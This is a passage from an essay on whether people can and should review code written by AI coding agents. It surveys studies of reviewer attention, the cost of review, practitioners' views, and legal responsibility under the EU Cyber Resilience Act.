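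Plausible-looking code is nearly as much of a problem. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% had trouble spotting its faults. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of patches that both passed their tests. Besides correctness, participants valued patches that made clear how they fixed the vulnerability. That preference is reasonable, but agents can explain a wrong patch as clearly as a right one.

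The researchers then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the two patches. Most ignored this, but some switched to that patch. Suspicion of AI can therefore change a reviewer's choice without helping them find a flaw.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at complex labelled passages, but the length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely someone is reading, did not change. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not count how many the practitioners found.

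Reviewers may also grow less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. They approved 28% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell over the same period.

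Yu and colleagues think habit explains the increase in approvals and decrease in comments better than justified trust does, because a reviewer who only trusted the agent more would keep inspecting as closely. The argument is weaker than it looks because reviewers usually comment when they object to something, so better code would also produce this pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and can't rule out this explanation.

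Inattention is clearest when developers approve an agent's actions, rather than when they review its code. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running a privileged command or reading a file of passwords. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who hadn't (70% compared with 43%). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

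Finally, some reviewers could not have written the code they are reading. Haynes describes a flaw in the Vyper compiler that depended on the order of two lines. When a program copied an array (a list of values) onto itself, the compiler stored the new length before copying the contents. A safety check then compared array positions with the wrong length and accepted some it should have rejected. Both orders pass every functional test. A compiler specialist might stop to examine those lines, but most programmers would not, and the physiotherapist would not know that order mattered.

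None of these studies measures what share of the flaws people catch in agents' code. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the test-passing patches they saw, after an adjustment for noise, but nobody knows how many flaws they missed in the patches they accepted.

### More code than people can read

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic sells Claude, but reviewing everything would still require people to read every line. According to research that Monperrus cites, developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. At the same reading speed, reviewing 45 times as much code would take at least 4.5 times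 their total working hours.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how one software company handled a smaller increase. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. Ten months later, the company was close to that target. It was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68% of the pull requests, down from 89%, and left a written comment on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

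The rest of the human reviews were approvals without comments. But pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than similar ones without the label, and took about 20% longer to merge once human review began. So developers can be right that they review agents' code more strictly, even as people closely review a shrinking share of all code.

The company's code did not become visibly worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the strongest evidence so far that a company can read less of its code without a sudden loss of quality. But an unexploited vulnerability gives developers no reason to undo a change, and a poor design can take years to cause problems. The company also had unusual conditions, including an unlimited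 budget for AI tools and many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

Fable 5.1's run on Endor Labs' security tasks cost $672, or about $10 for each of its 67 secure patches. To find those, somebody would have to review all 156 working patches. Haynes estimated that this would cost $7,800, at half an hour per patch and $100 an hour.

Both the half hour and the hourly rate are assumptions. At ten minutes per patch, the total would be $2,600. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would find the flaws. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it benefits if readers conclude that human review is too expensive.

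Better models raise the total cost of review, as Haynes argues, because they produce more working patches to read, but they don't raise the cost per secure patch. On the same assumptions, reviewing the 99 working patches from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 would have cost $4,950 and yielded 14 secure ones, or about $354 per secure patch, compared with about $116 for Fable 5.1.

### How much people think they should read

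SQLite, a database built into most phones and web browsers, has a stricter policy than reading every line of agents' code. The project does not accept such code, according to its instructions for coding agents, which Willison (2026) reprinted in part. Its developers will review a short, well-written pull request as a demonstration of an idea, then write the change themselves. A mature project can do this more easily than a start-up can.

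Many professionals let agents write the code but keep close control of it. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* gives four reasons. The developers it studied cared about engineering principles that they found hard to get agents to follow, and they were building products that other people depended on. They often knew their projects far better than the agent did, so handing over the work led to frustrating rounds of correction. When an agent failed in an area they didn't know, the repair could take a long time.

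That study dates from 2025, and Willison, an experienced developer, has since changed his view of code review. In October of that year, Willison (2025) suspected that a key skill was sensing when an agent's code did not need close review, and found the idea "deeply uncomfortable". By May 2026 he had stopped reading every line of his production code. In August, Willison (2026) wrote that reading every line "has never been the most effective way to validate a change". He accepts any method that lets a developer confidently verify that the agent made the right change.

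He has a point, since running a program exposes many mistakes that a reader would miss. But some flaws are easier to find by reading, such as the one in Home Assistant's error log.

*PR review when everyone has LLMs*, a September 2026 blog post, cites antirez, the respected programmer who created the Redis database, as someone who thinks reading code is unnecessary. The post's author takes the idea seriously but disagrees, arguing that the code is the "ground truth" about what a program does and that responsible developers still need some connection to it.

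One compromise is to read the specification and the tests but not the code. The video-maker did something similar when he wrote his tests by hand and accepted any code that passed them. On the booking site, a careful reader of the tests could have noticed that "until the day before" had become 24 hours, but would probably have missed the path traversal flaw, because neither the request nor the tests mentioned file names with dots in them.

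In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani prefers to review code more closely when the risk is higher. He argues that a solo developer with no users needs a different kind of review from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. He also thinks review used to keep up with new code only by a "happy accident", because senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it.

Monperrus would hand most review to other agents. He argues that people who must approve every agent-written change eventually approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, so their review delays the work without making it safer. The fall in written comments at the company that He and colleagues studied fits this prediction. Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person is legally accountable, so in practice his position is closer to Osmani's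 than his title suggests.

The argument for replacing human reviewers with agents is weakest on whether the agents are capable enough. Monperrus relies partly on scores from SWE-bench, which has faulty tests, and even the best AI reviewer in Shen and colleagues' experiment accepted nearly half of the wrong patches.

Anthropic, which has more agent-written code to check than most companies, relies heavily on automation. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote in a September statement that Willison (2026) reposted that production code by Claude should meet a "higher bar than if it was written by a human". The safeguards he lists include tests, daily fuzzing, and automated code and security reviews. He warns that without them the code can become hard to maintain.

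### Working out whether a review is worth it

A review pays for itself if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the code has a serious flaw, *r* is the share of such flaws that the review would catch, *L* is the average loss if the flaw stays, and *C* is the cost of the review. The average loss has to allow for flaws that nobody ever exploits. If a flaw in the booking site has a 10% chance of leading to a breach that costs $50,000, *L* is $5,000.

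The figures in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

| What to review | *p* | *r* | *L* | Expected saving | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private script that renames holiday photos, used once | 5% | 50% | $50 | $1.25 | $50 |
| A new colour for the cancel button | 0.1% | 50% | $5,000 | $2.50 | $10 |
| A change to who can open an appointment | 10% | 50% | $5,000 | $250 | $100 |
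| The whole booking site before it goes online | 80% | 50% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $800 |

The booking site is worth reviewing, but the script is not. Once the site is online, the rule means reviewing risky changes, such as those to permissions, and skipping low-risk ones, such as a new colour. This assumes someone can tell which kind of change a patch contains. An agent asked for a new colour might also alter the permissions, so it is worth checking which files it touched.

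The loss from the script is only $50 because the physiotherapist has a backup of her photos. If she had no backup, she might value the lost photos at $5,000, and the expected saving from a review would rise to $125. Copying the folder first would still be better than paying someone $50 to read the script.

The least certain number is *r*, the share of serious flaws that a review catches, since nobody has measured it for agents' code. For the whole site, the review breaks even if *r* is 20%, because 0.8 × 0.2 × $5,000 is $800. A competent developer may well manage that. If the physiotherapist reads the code herself, *r* is close to zero, and she would do better to spend the time trying to open one client's appointment while logged in as another.

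Review helps only if somebody fixes the flaws it finds. According to SC Media UK's *Vibe Coding Risks Are Real*, 75% of firms surveyed by the security company Checkmarx admitted that they at least sometimes release code they know is vulnerable.

Automated checks can also reduce the expected saving from human review. Suppose an AI audit and its repairs lower *p* from 80% to 50%. The remaining flaws are likely to be subtle, so *r* might fall from 50% to 30%. The expected saving would then be $750, slightly less than the review's $800 price. The physiotherapist could instead pay the developer to read only the code that handles logins and permissions.

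The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. If a breach reveals why clients saw the physiotherapist, they bear much of the harm. If she bears only $500 of the $5,000 loss, reviewing the site saves her an expected $200, which gives her a financial reason to skip a review worth $2,000 to everyone together.

### Who answers for code that nobody read

The companies that make the tools generally leave responsibility with the user. Lovable took that position over its customers' open databases. OpenAI's terms of use that took effect in December 2024 require users to evaluate the output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Users who can't evaluate code, like the physiotherapist, can still accept such terms with one click.

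In March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that AI-generated code currently presents "intolerable risks" for many organisations (ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*). Its head, Richard Horne, also called vibe coding a huge opportunity, because software that people write by hand is "consistently vulnerable" (Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*). According to The Record, the agency advises having AI systems write secure code by default, verifying the integrity of the models, and expanding automated review and testing. Toolmakers are in a better position to do much of this than users who don't program.

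In its *Security* guidance, the British government's environment department, Defra, requires its developers to treat AI output like a contribution from an outsider, scan it for passwords and keys, and put it through the same security checks as code written by hand.

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also required people who make and sell software to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. As adopted in 2024, the Act gives them 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. They must also report severe security incidents. The smallest companies do not face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report. Most of the Act's other requirements,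 including those on secure design, apply from December 2027.

A manufacturer under the Act is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. A person who sells an app that an agent wrote is therefore its manufacturer, whether or not anyone has read the code. The booking site is probably outside the Act, which generally doesn't cover ordinary websites, although data protection law still applies to the client records. If the physiotherapist turned her calendar into an app and sold it to colleagues in the EU, the reporting duty would apply to her. She would then have three days to describe the flaw in code she had never read and what she had done about it.
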